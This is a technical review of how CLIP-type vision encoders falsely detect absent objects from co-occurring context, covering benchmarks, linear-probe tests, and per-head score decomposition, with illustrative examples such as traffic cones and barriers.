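The length of the vectors also limits how many distinctions the encoder can represent. If every score in a table of images and captions is a dot product of two vectors with $d$ numbers, the table has rank at most $d$, which means that every row is a mixture of the same $d$ patterns. The ideal table can have a much higher rank. *Weighted Point Set Embedding* shows that capturing it completely would take more dimensions than there are distinct instances in the data, which isn't feasible. An encoder with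 512 numbers therefore has to leave out some distinctions. Training does least to preserve those that rarely decide which caption in a batch is right, and the difference between a cone and a barrier may well be one of them. A longer vector would preserve more distinctions, but it wouldn't help where the captions don't make any.

### Scores for absent parts and objects

The most direct test of concept hallucination compares prompt scores with and without the concept in the image. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* because many researchers use CLIP scores to build classifiers that first list the concepts in an image and then infer its class from the list. If the scores don't depend on whether a concept is visible, the list is misleading.

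They chose a class, a concept strongly linked to that class, and a second class without the concept. This gave three sets of images for each concept. For "tail", for example, they compared tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without a visible tail, and gondolas. They sampled images at random for each combination and repeated this 10 times.

They used ten combinations from ImageNet, nine from MonumAI and ten from CUB. MonumAI has 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, and its concepts are elements such as a trefoil arch. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as "long tail" and "white belly". The table gives the average CLIP score and its spread, and the scores look like cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the fraction of cases in which the images without the concept scored higher than those with it.

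| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 ± 2.45 | 18.09 ± 2.38 | 16.71 ± 2.75 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 ± 1.74 | 15.61 ± 1.65 | 12.73 ± 2.06 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 ± 1.93 | 19.18 ± 1.37 | 14.82 ± 1.80 | 40% |

On MonumAI and ImageNet, a visible concept raised the average score by 0.07 and 0.17 points. The right class raised it by 1.38 and 4.36 points even when the concept was absent, roughly 20 and 26 times as much. On CUB, the images without the concept scored slightly higher. Random scores would fail 50% of the time, so a 40% failure rate is only a little better. Kazmierczak and colleagues also measured how often an image with the concept outranks one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The original score achieved 0.55 on MonumAI, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.49 on CUB. CHILI, their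 method for separating an object's contribution from that of its context, raised these values to between 0.53 and 0.60.

The scores also varied by about 1.4 to 2.8 points within each set of images. The ideal gap between cones and barriers in the invented example is 1.8 points on this scale, so ordinary variation between photographs could hide much of a gap that size.

These results probably overstate the problem for cones. Most of the concepts are parts or features of a class, such as the tail of a cat or the dial of a clock. Nearly every cat has a tail, so captions rarely mention it, and training does little to teach the encoder to represent whether it is visible. A cone, by contrast, is a separate object that captions often mention, and many road works have none.

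The images without the concept were also more often close-ups. Kazmierczak and colleagues say this raises those images' scores and so hides part of the concept's effect. The CUB labels came from an automatic detector, so some birds in the "absent" set may have had the feature.

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested CLIP on whole objects. To automatically find pictures in which the scene suggests a missing object, they gave each type of object five "partners", the other types with which it had the highest PMI in a dataset's annotations. This is the same ratio as before, applied to pairs of objects in a photograph instead of images and captions. A traffic cone's partners might be barriers, trucks and road signs, though their COCO test does not include traffic cones.

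Mohammad and Younis tested a detector that should return a positive when an object is missing from a picture containing at least two of the objects that usually appear with it. The detector applies a threshold to the difference between the CLIP scores for "a photo of a ..." and "a photo with no ...". They measured its error rates on 1,200 COCO items, with the object absent in half of them and present in the other half.

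The detector recognised that the object was missing in about 226 of the 600 pictures without it (a sensitivity of 0.377), and wrongly reported it missing in about 128 of the 600 pictures that contained it (a false positive rate of 0.213). If the same decisions were used to detect the object itself, CLIP would correctly find it in 79% of the pictures that contain it, but would also report it in 62% of the pictures that contain only its partners. This is better than chance, but a false positive rate of 62% would make CLIP useless as a cone detector at road works.

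Part of the weakness may come from the prompts. Both name the object, so the comparison depends on how well the text encoder represents the word "no". A detector with a different prompt or threshold could have quite different error rates.

For two other photo collections, OpenImages and Objects365, Mohammad and Younis used a conventional object detector, which searches the image region by region, instead of CLIP to decide whether an object was absent. They explain that detectors built only on a contrastive encoder give similar scores to objects that are present and objects that are plausible but absent.

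Liu, Ji and colleagues tested the same weakness with complete captions in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024). Their benchmark, OHD-Caps, has 500 images from each of three captioned collections: COCO, Flickr30K and the part of NoCaps whose objects don't occur in COCO. Each image comes with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones.

To make the wrong captions, the researchers identified the objects in each image with a segmentation model. They then chose three groups of three objects absent from the image: objects picked at random, objects common in the whole dataset, and objects that often appear together with those in the image. GPT-4 added one, two or all three objects of a group to the correct caption, which gives seven captions per group and 21 in all. For the other six captions, GPT-4 removed one or two real objects, or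 changed some other detail if the caption didn't mention those objects.

CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the correct caption the highest score for 19.0% of the images, compared with 3.6% for guessing. The largest SigLIP model tested reached 39.6%. The best result was 48.7%, from BLIP-2 used with a component that processes the image and caption together.

The 19% score may make the model look worse than it is, because the correct caption has to rank above all 27 others. If the 27 comparisons were independent, losing just 6% of them would produce this score, since 0.94 to the power of 27 is about 0.19. The actual share lost may be higher, because many of the wrong captions contain the same inserted object, so the comparisons aren't independent. The score also combines random, common and co-occurring objects, so it doesn't show how much co-occurrence adds.

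Liu, Ji and colleagues blame CLIP's training batches, in which the wrong captions are easy to rule out, and their remedy partly supports this explanation. Fine-tuning with altered captions raised the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32's score from 14.3% to 82.5%. However, they made the training and test captions the same way, so the model may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4's alterations. Using a fine-tuned encoder in LLaVA-1.5 raised its score on a hallucination test with NoCaps images by much less, from 80.2 to 83.2.

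### How associations change the score

None of these tests changes only the association between two things. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, came closer with pictures of fruit and vegetables. They showed CLIP a lemon next to an eggplant and had it complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with one of five colours. CLIP chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the eggplant.

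They repeated the test on 494 images, each with two different fruits or vegetables on a white background. With a single object, CLIP was almost always right. With two objects, it named the right colour less often than the 20% expected from guessing, and named the colour of the other object about 80% of the time. They call this the concept association bias and measure it as

$$\text{bias}=\frac{A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{right}}+1}{2}$$

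where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the share of answers with the colour of the object in question and $A_{\text{other}}$ the share with the colour of the other one. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means that the model always picks the wrong object's colour. CLIP's value was therefore around 0.8 or higher.

Yamada and colleagues explain this by comparing the image and the text to two bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already covers the lemon and its yellow colour. The word "purple" adds information about the eggplant, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does.

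If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear when the colours are unusual. The researchers tested this by generating pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP still named the colour of a single object correctly in about 80% of cases. With two objects in the picture, it chose each colour about equally often. Only the association had been removed, so this is good evidence that it caused the preference for the wrong colour. CLIP also has a second weakness, since it still couldn't connect the colour to the right object without the association.

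Yamada and colleagues found the bias with object parts as well as colours. They tested eight pairs of an object and its part, such as a camera and its lens, in 356 computer-generated scenes. They also tried words that ConceptNet, a database of word relations, lists as related to an object. The bias shrank as the relation weakened, though the results were noisy.

Some of the related words are close in meaning to the object, such as "feline" and "kitten" for a cat, while others name things usually found with it, such as "pillows" for a bed. The result therefore fits either explanation for the confusion between cones and barriers. It does suggest that a word can partly match an associated object, so "traffic cone" might score higher than it should on a barrier. A longer prompt such as "a traffic cone at road works" could make this worse, since "road works" matches any road works. Yamada and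 colleagues did not test either prediction, because they used prompts about properties of objects that were in the picture.

The same bias appeared in photographs from VQA-v2, a collection of questions about images. Yamada and colleagues looked through 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions and attributed about 50 to this bias. The bias was strongest in models trained contrastively or trained to judge whether an image and text match, and weaker in models that generate text word by word. OFA, which was trained only to generate, showed little or none.

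How often two words appear together in the training captions also affects recognition. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs among 21,718 common words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions. PMI is high when two words share captions more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A language model then wrote captions for 200,000 pairs, and an image generator turned the captions into pictures. Each picture combined an ImageNet object with something else, and CLIP had to name the ImageNet object.

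A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised the objects more often when the two words had a high pointwise mutual information (PMI). Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher in the top 5% of PMI values than in the bottom 5%. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must be for averages over groups of pictures, because a 14-point gap would give a much lower correlation for individual pictures. Across four models of increasing size, the gap shrank only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

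To rule out the possibility that the image generator draws unusual combinations less well, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object, at most a tenth of the size of the original, into ordinary ImageNet photographs. The main object was unchanged except where the pasted picture covered it. The gap was still 10 points, and the correlation was 0.75. Fine-tuning on photographs edited this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but hardly changed the results on the generated pictures.

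These experiments measure failures to recognise objects that are present. A cone in a kitchen may be harder for CLIP to recognise than a cone at road works, because "cone" and "kitchen" rarely appear in the same caption. If familiar surroundings raise CLIP's score for an object that is present, they probably also raise it when the object is absent, but Qu and Xie's experiments with CLIP don't test this.

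### Multimodal models

There is some evidence of such false alarms in multimodal models. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA tended to answer "Yes" to questions about concepts with a high PMI, whether or not that was correct. Part of this tendency could come from the language model, which has also learned which things tend to occur together.

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for such errors on a much larger scale. For each of 380 types of object, a language model described 50 scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. A second version of the search generated images and adjusted them until the tested model reported the object but a separate object detector didn't.

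The search used the descriptions and generated images as queries to find real photographs in ReLAION-5B, a collection of web images. A photograph counted as a success if the model answered "Yes" to "Can you see a ... in this image?" and the object detector found no such object. For each success, the search then retrieved 50 more photographs with similar CLIP embeddings and kept those that caused the same error. Across three models, it found more than 19,000 groups of photographs, containing over 950,000 images.

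Some of these groups are clear cases of co-occurrence. One model falsely detected water cannons in pictures of fireboats that had none, ptarmigans (a kind of mountain bird) on empty mountainsides, and cellos in pictures of sheet music. Others are harder to explain, such as leopards in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, may be part of the reason, although the beads in these photographs were of another kind. They checked ten images per object for one of the models and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear, so most of the errors are real.

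The image encoder made a large difference. Augustin and colleagues compared models with the same language model and either a CLIP or a SigLIP encoder. The collected photographs misled the CLIP version 60% of the time and the SigLIP version 43% of the time. The SigLIP version was also less likely to answer "Yes" when the object was present, but by only 6 percentage points (77% compared to 83%). The search might have favoured SigLIP, since two of the three models it targeted use CLIP. However, the third, PaliGemma, uses SigLIP, and the photographs that misled it also misled the CLIP version more often than the SigLIP version, by about 15 percentage points.

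A more controlled test is to remove an object from a photograph and leave its surroundings unchanged. Mohammad and Younis did this with 100 COCO images, using a program to fill in the erased area. They asked each model whether the erased object was in the picture, then asked about an unrelated object that had never been there. The second question measures how often the model answers "Yes" regardless of the scene.

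Across 30 open models, several of them released in 2026, the average probability of a wrong "Yes" was 27 percentage points higher for the erased object than for the unrelated one. Erasing can leave traces such as a shadow, and an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the images. Excluding those images reduced the difference to 23 points. This experiment is similar to the road works test, except that the cones would have been in the original photograph and then erased.

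Mohammad and Younis also used unedited photographs in which the object was absent and at least two of its partners were present. All 21 models gave the right answer on the same 70% or so of the questions about COCO photographs, compared with 31% for OpenImages and 35 to 41% for Objects365. The models may have been trained on COCO's photographs, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

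How often such cases occur depends on the application. Only 6.7% of the questions that people wrote about the presence of objects in VQAv2 photographs concerned an absent object when at least two objects that often appear with it were in the picture. For a cone detector running on road footage, every set of road works without cones would be such a case.

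## Whether the encoder loses the difference or the score misses it

When a balloon detector mistakes a red traffic light for a balloon, the problem may be in the embedding or in how the detector uses it. If the encoder gives balloons and traffic lights the same range of vectors, no detector that uses only those vectors can tell them apart, and fixing the problem requires another encoder or a closer picture. If the vectors differ but the prompt score barely reflects the difference, a better classifier on the same vectors may be enough.

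### The two hypotheses

Let $p_B(x)$ and $p_L(x)$ be the distributions of the embeddings of photographs with red balloons and with red traffic lights. For equal numbers of both, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

$$e_{\min}=\frac{1}{2}\int\min\big(p_B(x),\,p_L(x)\big)\,dx$$

The encoder has lost the difference if this number is high. It is 50% if the two distributions are identical. The difference is unread if the number is low but the prompt scores of the two objects still overlap. With $t$ as the prompt's vector and $\mu_B$ and $\mu_L$ as the average embeddings of the two objects, the average prompt scores differ by

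$$t\cdot(\mu_B-\mu_L)=\lVert\mu_B-\mu_L\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the prompt's vector and the line that joins the two averages. Suppose that the averages are 0.32 apart and $\theta$ is 85 degrees. The average scores then differ by only 0.028. If the scores for each object follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, even the best threshold puts about 24% of the photographs on the wrong side.

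A classifier that measures position along the line between the averages uses the full 0.32 separating them. If the standard deviation along that line is 0.08, the classifier's error rate is about 2%, so the encoder preserved the difference but the prompt's score didn't reflect it. If the standard deviation is 0.32, the error rate is about 31%, and the encoder has lost much of the difference unless another classifier does better.

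If a linear probe separates the objects in new scenes where the prompt fails, that is good evidence that the encoder keeps the difference and the score misses it, because the probe and the prompt use the same image vectors. It is also good evidence if changing only the text removes the errors. Showing that the encoder loses the difference is harder, because a probe can also fail when it has too few examples or when the boundary between the objects is curved. The case for loss is stronger when more flexible classifiers also fail and another encoder succeeds with the same pixels. The explanation can also vary between pictures. The encoder may lose the difference when a balloon is three pixels wide but represent it clearly when the balloon is large, in a direction that has little effect on the prompt's score.

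### Colours and shapes in one vector

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh) gives the most direct evidence of differences that the image embedding holds but the score misses. CLIP often can't tell whether "an orange square and a blue triangle" or "a blue square and an orange triangle" is the right caption for a picture. Some researchers had concluded that it treats a picture as an unordered list of colours and shapes. Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether this is true of the image embeddings themselves.

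One experiment used generated scenes with two different shapes, each in any of eight colours, and a linear probe for each shape, trained to name its colour. In test scenes with combinations that didn't occur in training, the probes were right 96% of the time. Knowing both colours but not which shape had which would give about 56%, since the two colours are the same in one scene out of eight and a guess would be right half the time in the others. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right in 58% of these test scenes.

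Accuracy fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes, which had up to ten. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, because a shape could appear several times and the probe had to name all its colours. The drop still suggests that a linear probe recovers less information from crowded scenes.

A second experiment used scenes of green spheres and red cubes, half of which also contained a single red sphere. Every scene already had red objects and spheres, so a list of its colours and shapes wouldn't reveal the red sphere. For each number of objects, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 800 images and tested it on 100. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. Comparing the image with two captions, one of which mentioned the red sphere, gave about 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier on an untrained CLIP encoder also did no better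 than guessing, so a long vector alone doesn't make the task easy.

These results show that the vector can contain the information even when comparing it with captions doesn't reveal it, but they don't show that a balloon detector would work. With 100 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Each classifier had to detect one fixed target in artificial pictures much like its training pictures. A classifier with 80% accuracy could also have a false positive rate of 20%, which is far too high if the target is rare.

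Koishigarina and colleagues then changed only the text side. They learned a matrix $A$ that turns each text embedding $t$ into $At$, and used $x\cdot At$ as the score. On the two-shape scenes, accuracy in choosing between captions rose from 58% to 95%. The image embeddings had not changed, so they must already have contained the information needed to tell the captions apart.

The probes also show that the original score missed which colour belongs to which shape because the two encoders had stored this information in largely different directions, which a dot product can't match up. The weights of the image probes and the text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20, which rose to 0.75 once the matrix had transformed the text embeddings.

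The matrix helped with photographs too. In one part of SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are made by swapping words in the right ones, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%. Retraining all of CLIP's weights on similar examples gave 75%. However, the matrix slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures of single objects. A score that gives more weight to one distinction can give less to others, so anyone who adjusts it to separate balloons from traffic lights should also check its accuracy on other objects.

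### Scoring the nouns separately

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, also kept the image embeddings and changed the score. Their F-CLIPScore averages the score of the whole caption $s$ with the scores of its $N$ nouns:

$$F(x,s)=\frac{\text{score}(x,s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{score}(x,n_i)}{N+1}$$

Suppose that a photograph of a dog on a beach scores 0.30 with "a dog on a beach" and 0.31 with "a dog and a frisbee on a beach". The wrong caption ranks higher on the ordinary score. If the photograph scores 0.26 with "dog", 0.25 with "beach" and 0.17 with "frisbee", averaging each caption's score with the scores of its nouns gives 0.27 for the right caption and 0.25 for the wrong one, so the right caption ranks higher.

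Oh and Hwang used the OHD-Caps benchmark, in which the right caption has to outrank 27 altered ones. Accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2% on the COCO images, with the same gain on Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. So the image embeddings contained more information about absent objects than the whole-caption scores indicated.

Part of the gain may instead come from a penalty on extra nouns. A single noun may tend to score lower than a whole caption that fits the picture, so each added noun would lower the average even when the object is there. If the frisbee were really on the beach and scored 0.25, the longer caption would still score slightly below 0.27. Most of the wrong captions in OHD-Caps add an object, so this penalty would help to reject them. But it would also favour the benchmark's captions that leave out a real object, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Adding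 nouns for objects that are in the picture but not in the original caption would test this.

Fine-tuning both encoders on such captions gave 84% to 89%, so changing the formula recovers only part of what training can. The rest of the gain could come from the image encoder capturing information it had lost, or from the text encoder learning to match image information better. Oh and Hwang found some signs that the text encoder was responsible. Fine-tuning moved the text embeddings differently for captions with and without false objects, while the image embeddings moved about equally whether or not CLIP had originally chosen the right caption.

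This method helps little with a detector whose prompt is "a photo of a red balloon", because the prompt names only one object. If that prompt scores high on a traffic light, it has no other noun that the method could use to correct the score.

### What a comparison with LLaVA can show

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so if LLaVA recognises objects that CLIP's own score misses, the encoder can't have lost them completely. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared the two on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which objects are present in COCO photographs. They gave CLIP two sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", one about an object in the photograph and one about an absent object, and checked which scored higher. LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions. The table gives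 the accuracy, in percent, of CLIP and two sizes of LLaVA.

| Absent object | CLIP | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 | 87.4 | 91.3 |
| Common in the dataset | 87.3 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Often found with objects in the picture | 86.0 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Jing and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training partly makes up for CLIP's errors, citing the difference between 91.3% and 83.3%. That difference is the largest in the table, and it applies only to random objects and the larger model. CLIP does slightly better than both versions of LLaVA on absent objects that often appear with those in the picture, which is the situation a cone detector faces at road works. CLIP also does worst on random objects, which is odd because they should be the easiest to rule out.

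The two tasks aren't equally hard either. CLIP only has to rank two sentences, while LLaVA has to answer about each object separately and can lose points by answering "Yes" too often. A fairer comparison would give both models one object at a time and choose CLIP's threshold using other photographs.

Even a clear lead for LLaVA wouldn't show that the information is in CLIP's single embedding, because LLaVA receives the patch vectors instead. A small balloon could strongly affect a few patch vectors but barely change the single embedding. Checking this would require training probes on both, with the same photographs.

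Jing and colleagues also looked for the source of LLaVA's errors. When given a list of the objects instead of the picture, the language model inside LLaVA-13B answered more than 99% of the questions correctly. This task is close to looking up a word in a list, but the result makes the visual part the more likely source of the errors. The projector, the small network that converts the patch vectors for the language model, seems to lose little information. A linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet was 72.0% before the projector and 70.8% after it. The information needed to answer correctly may therefore be absent from the patch vectors, or the language model may be unable to use it in the form it receives.

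### The geometric argument

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of training can fix some of CLIP's errors. They claim to prove that a CLIP-type embedding space can't represent both which objects are in a picture and which attribute belongs to which object. In the argument below, $i(\cdot)$ denotes image embeddings and $t(\cdot)$ denotes text embeddings.

1. Every image and every text is a vector of length 1, and the cosine is the only score. The encoders may otherwise place the vectors wherever they like.
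2. A picture of two objects must score higher with the name of either object than with the name of an absent one.
3. The best vector for a picture of objects $x$ and $y$ is therefore as close as possible to $i(x)$ and $i(y)$, and as far as possible from the vectors of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, this best vector points in the direction of $i(x)+i(y)$.
4. Changing an object's colour should move its vector only a little, towards the word for the colour. A red $x$ is then $(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(\text{red})$, with a small $\delta$. If $x$ and $y$ are equally related to red, as a car and a ball might be, $p$ is the same for both. The colour black works in the same way, with a number $q$.
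5. A picture of a red $x$ and a black $y$ therefore has an embedding in the direction of

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{black})$$

A black $x$ and a red $y$ give exactly the same sum, so the two pictures have the same embedding.

If this were right, it would limit the encoder, not only cosine scoring, because no classifier can separate two pictures with identical vectors. Kang and colleagues draw this conclusion and say that fine-tuning CLIP or transforming its embeddings can't solve the problem.

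The weak point is the move from the second statement to the third. The second only requires some scores to be higher than others, and many vectors satisfy that. The third picks a single best vector and treats it as the only one allowed. Let $u$ be that vector, scaled to length 1, and let $b$ be a direction at right angles to $u$ and to the names of all objects. The encoder could then use

$$\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,u+\eta\,b\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,u-\eta\,b$$

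for the two ways of assigning the colours. With $\eta=0.1$, every score with an object's name shrinks by the same 0.5%, so their order doesn't change. The cosine between the two pictures is $1-2\eta^2=0.98$, so they are no longer identical. Both requirements hold at once, and a probe could read the difference along $b$.

The real embeddings don't fit the conclusion either. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes found the right colour for each shape 96% of the time, and their matrix made this information usable for matching captions to images, even though it is the kind of transformation that Kang and colleagues rule out. The geometric argument does describe a real tension, because a larger $b$ component leaves less of the vector's length for the objects. Training that mostly rewards naming objects will therefore tend to keep that component small, which makes the difference faint but still possible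 to represent.

The argument also does not apply to the basic confusion between a balloon and a traffic light, because the second statement assumes that the encoder can tell different objects apart. The argument matters more for a picture that contains both. A detector for red balloons could confuse a green balloon beside a red light with a red balloon beside a green light.

Kang and colleagues' remedy leaves CLIP's weights unchanged but uses more of its output. They calculate the cosine similarity between every word piece of the caption and every patch of the image, then train a small network on about 20,000 examples to judge the resulting grid. On WhatsUp, which tests the relative positions of objects, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% (guessing would give 25%). So the patch and word vectors together hold spatial information that the usual score misses. The experiment doesn't show whether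 the single image embedding also holds that information.

### What retraining the encoder adds

The CLIP-blind pairs that Tong and colleagues collected suggest that the encoder loses the difference, but they don't prove it. A probe might still separate such close embeddings, and Tong and colleagues tested the encoders only with captions. Each visual pattern has only 15 pairs, which is too few to train a probe.

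Image generators can also help show what an embedding contains. In *un²CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) passed photographs through CLIP and then through a generator that produces a picture from a CLIP embedding. The new picture sometimes had the object facing the wrong way or in the wrong place. These errors suggest that CLIP's encoder lost the information, because the generator is trained to use anything in the embedding that helps reproduce the image. However, the generator may also have failed to use some information that the embedding did contain.

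They then kept the generator fixed and fine-tuned the image encoder to make the reconstructions more accurate. Because the generator works only with embeddings like the original ones, the new embeddings stayed compatible with CLIP's text encoder. On MMVP-VLM, the caption test built from blind pairs, the score of CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, or from 26 to 44 of the 135 pairs. With a fine-tuned encoder, LLaVA-1.5's score on MMVP rose from 24.7% to 31.3%.

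Fine-tuning may produce this gain partly by moving existing information into directions that captions use, not only by adding new information. When Li and colleagues also let the generator change, the reconstructions became slightly more accurate, but the MMVP-VLM score was only 27.4%. An embedding can therefore contain more information about a picture and still match captions less well.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to bring the similarities it computes between images closer to DINOv2's (*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, 2025). They trained on pairs of ImageNet photographs, with a penalty for moving an embedding far from its original position, and left the text encoder unchanged. MMVP-VLM scores rose by 2.97, 2.96 and 2.22 percentage points for three versions of CLIP.

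Those gains amount to four, four and three pairs out of 135. Gong and colleagues measured 17.8% for the original ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, while Tong and colleagues had reported 19.3% for what should be the same model, a difference of two pairs. The selection of the pairs favours DINOv2, so the gain on other pairs could be even smaller.

Gong and colleagues' other tests are more informative because they use both prompts and linear probes. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14, with a new probe trained after fine-tuning.

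| Task | Prompts, original CLIP | Probe, original CLIP | Probe, fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 50.6 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Digits in street photographs | 57.0 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| Number of objects | 19.4 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| Distance between the closest objects | 20.2 | 23.0 | 30.8 |

For traffic signs, the probe adds 22 percentage points and fine-tuning only 1.6 more, so the embedding contained much that the prompts didn't pick up. For distances, a probe on the original encoder is hardly better than the prompts, and most of the improvement comes from changing the encoder. This is consistent with the encoder losing the information, or at least with a linear probe being unable to extract it. Counting shows both effects. The probes were trained on labelled examples of each task and the prompts weren't, so some of the probes' lead may come from fitting the particular pictures.

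Telling a balloon from a traffic light depends on what the object is, so it is more like recognising signs than measuring distances. For large, clear objects, the better guess is therefore that the encoder keeps the difference and the score misses it, but nobody has tested this pair.

### A test for one pair

A few hundred photographs of red balloons and red traffic lights are enough for the test. The two objects should have similar sizes and positions and appear in many kinds of scene. If all the balloons were at parties and all the lights in traffic, the probe could separate them by recognising the party. Photographs of the same scene should all go into either the training set or the test set, so that the probe can't rely on a background it has already seen.

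The tester then compares the score for "a photo of a red balloon" with the probe's output on the unseen scenes. A suitable measure is the share of pairs, each with one balloon photograph and one traffic light photograph, in which the balloon photograph gets the higher value. This measure needs no threshold, and guessing gives 50%. The difference between the scores for the balloon prompt and a traffic light prompt is also worth including, because adding a second prompt may be enough to tell the objects apart without any training.

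Suppose the single prompt gets 70%, the difference between the prompts gets 85% and the probe gets 97%. The embedding then contains the difference between the objects, and the single prompt misses much of it. If the probe also gets about 70%, the tester should try more training photographs and a more flexible classifier before concluding that the encoder has lost the difference. If a probe on the patch vectors then gets 95%, the loss would be between the patches and the single embedding. If the patch probe also fails but works on enlarged crops, the objects were probably too small in the original input.

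To check whether the probe relies on the backgrounds, the tester can cover the balloons and lights with identical grey patches and retrain the probe. If it doesn't, its accuracy should drop to about 50%.

Cones and roadblocks often appear in the same picture, so they need a different set of photographs. The useful comparison is between road works with both objects and the same road works with the cones removed. A probe trained on pictures of lone cones and lone roadblocks could do well on similar test pictures and still detect cones wherever there is a roadblock.

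## Which parts of the encoder carry the confusion

A probe can show that the embedding separates cones from barriers even though the "traffic cone" prompt still scores high on a barrier. Neither result shows which part of the picture raised the score, or where in the encoder this happened. If the patches with the barrier raised it, the encoder probably represents barriers as similar to cones. If the asphalt and an excavator raised it, the scene is the more likely cause. Some methods for locating the source only find activity that correlates with the mistake, while others give evidence of a cause by changing part of the encoder or the picture and measuring the effect.

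### Splitting a score by layer, head and patch

A Vision Transformer builds its output by addition. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the vectors that came in. The attention step consists of several "heads" that work in parallel with different weights. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this structure to write the image embedding as a sum:

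$$M(I)=u+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l,\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $M(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$ before CLIP rescales it to length 1, and $P$ is the final projection. After projection, $u$ is the starting value of the class token and $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds to it. The first sum runs over all layers $l$, heads $h$ and patches $i$, with $i=0$ for the class token. The vector $z_i^{l-1}$ is the representation of patch $i$ entering layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to this patch in head $h$, and $W^{l,h}$ is that head's matrix. The formula leaves out some normalisation steps, which change the size of the terms.

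The dot product of each $c_{i,l,h}$ with the prompt's vector $t$ is a single number, $A_{i,l,h}$. After division by the length of $M(I)$, these numbers add up to the prompt score:

$$\text{score}(I,t)=\sum_{l,h,i}A_{i,l,h}+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains the small terms from the MLPs and the starting value. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 vectors, so one score has 98,688 such contributions. Adding them up over layers and heads gives one number per patch, which makes a heatmap. Adding them up over patches gives one number per head.

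Most of the direct contributions to the image embedding have little effect on accuracy. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced everything the MLPs add directly to the embedding with its average over ImageNet, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all attention layers except the last four also had little effect. The direct contributions that affect accuracy therefore come mainly from the 64 attention heads in those four layers. Earlier layers still influence the embedding indirectly, because later layers use their output, but this influence is counted as part of the later layers' contributions.

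### A "traffic cone" score that comes from a barrier

Suppose a photograph of road works shows a striped barrier and an excavator but no traffic cone. The table splits the photograph's score for "a photo of a traffic cone" by region and by three groups of heads. All the numbers are invented.

| Region | Patches | Object heads | Colour heads | Location heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 40 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.130 |
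| Road | 120 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Excavator | 30 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Sky and buildings | 66 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| All regions | 256 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.200 |

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the score is 0.24, so a detector with a threshold of 0.22 fires. The barrier covers 16% of the patches but contributes 54% of the score.

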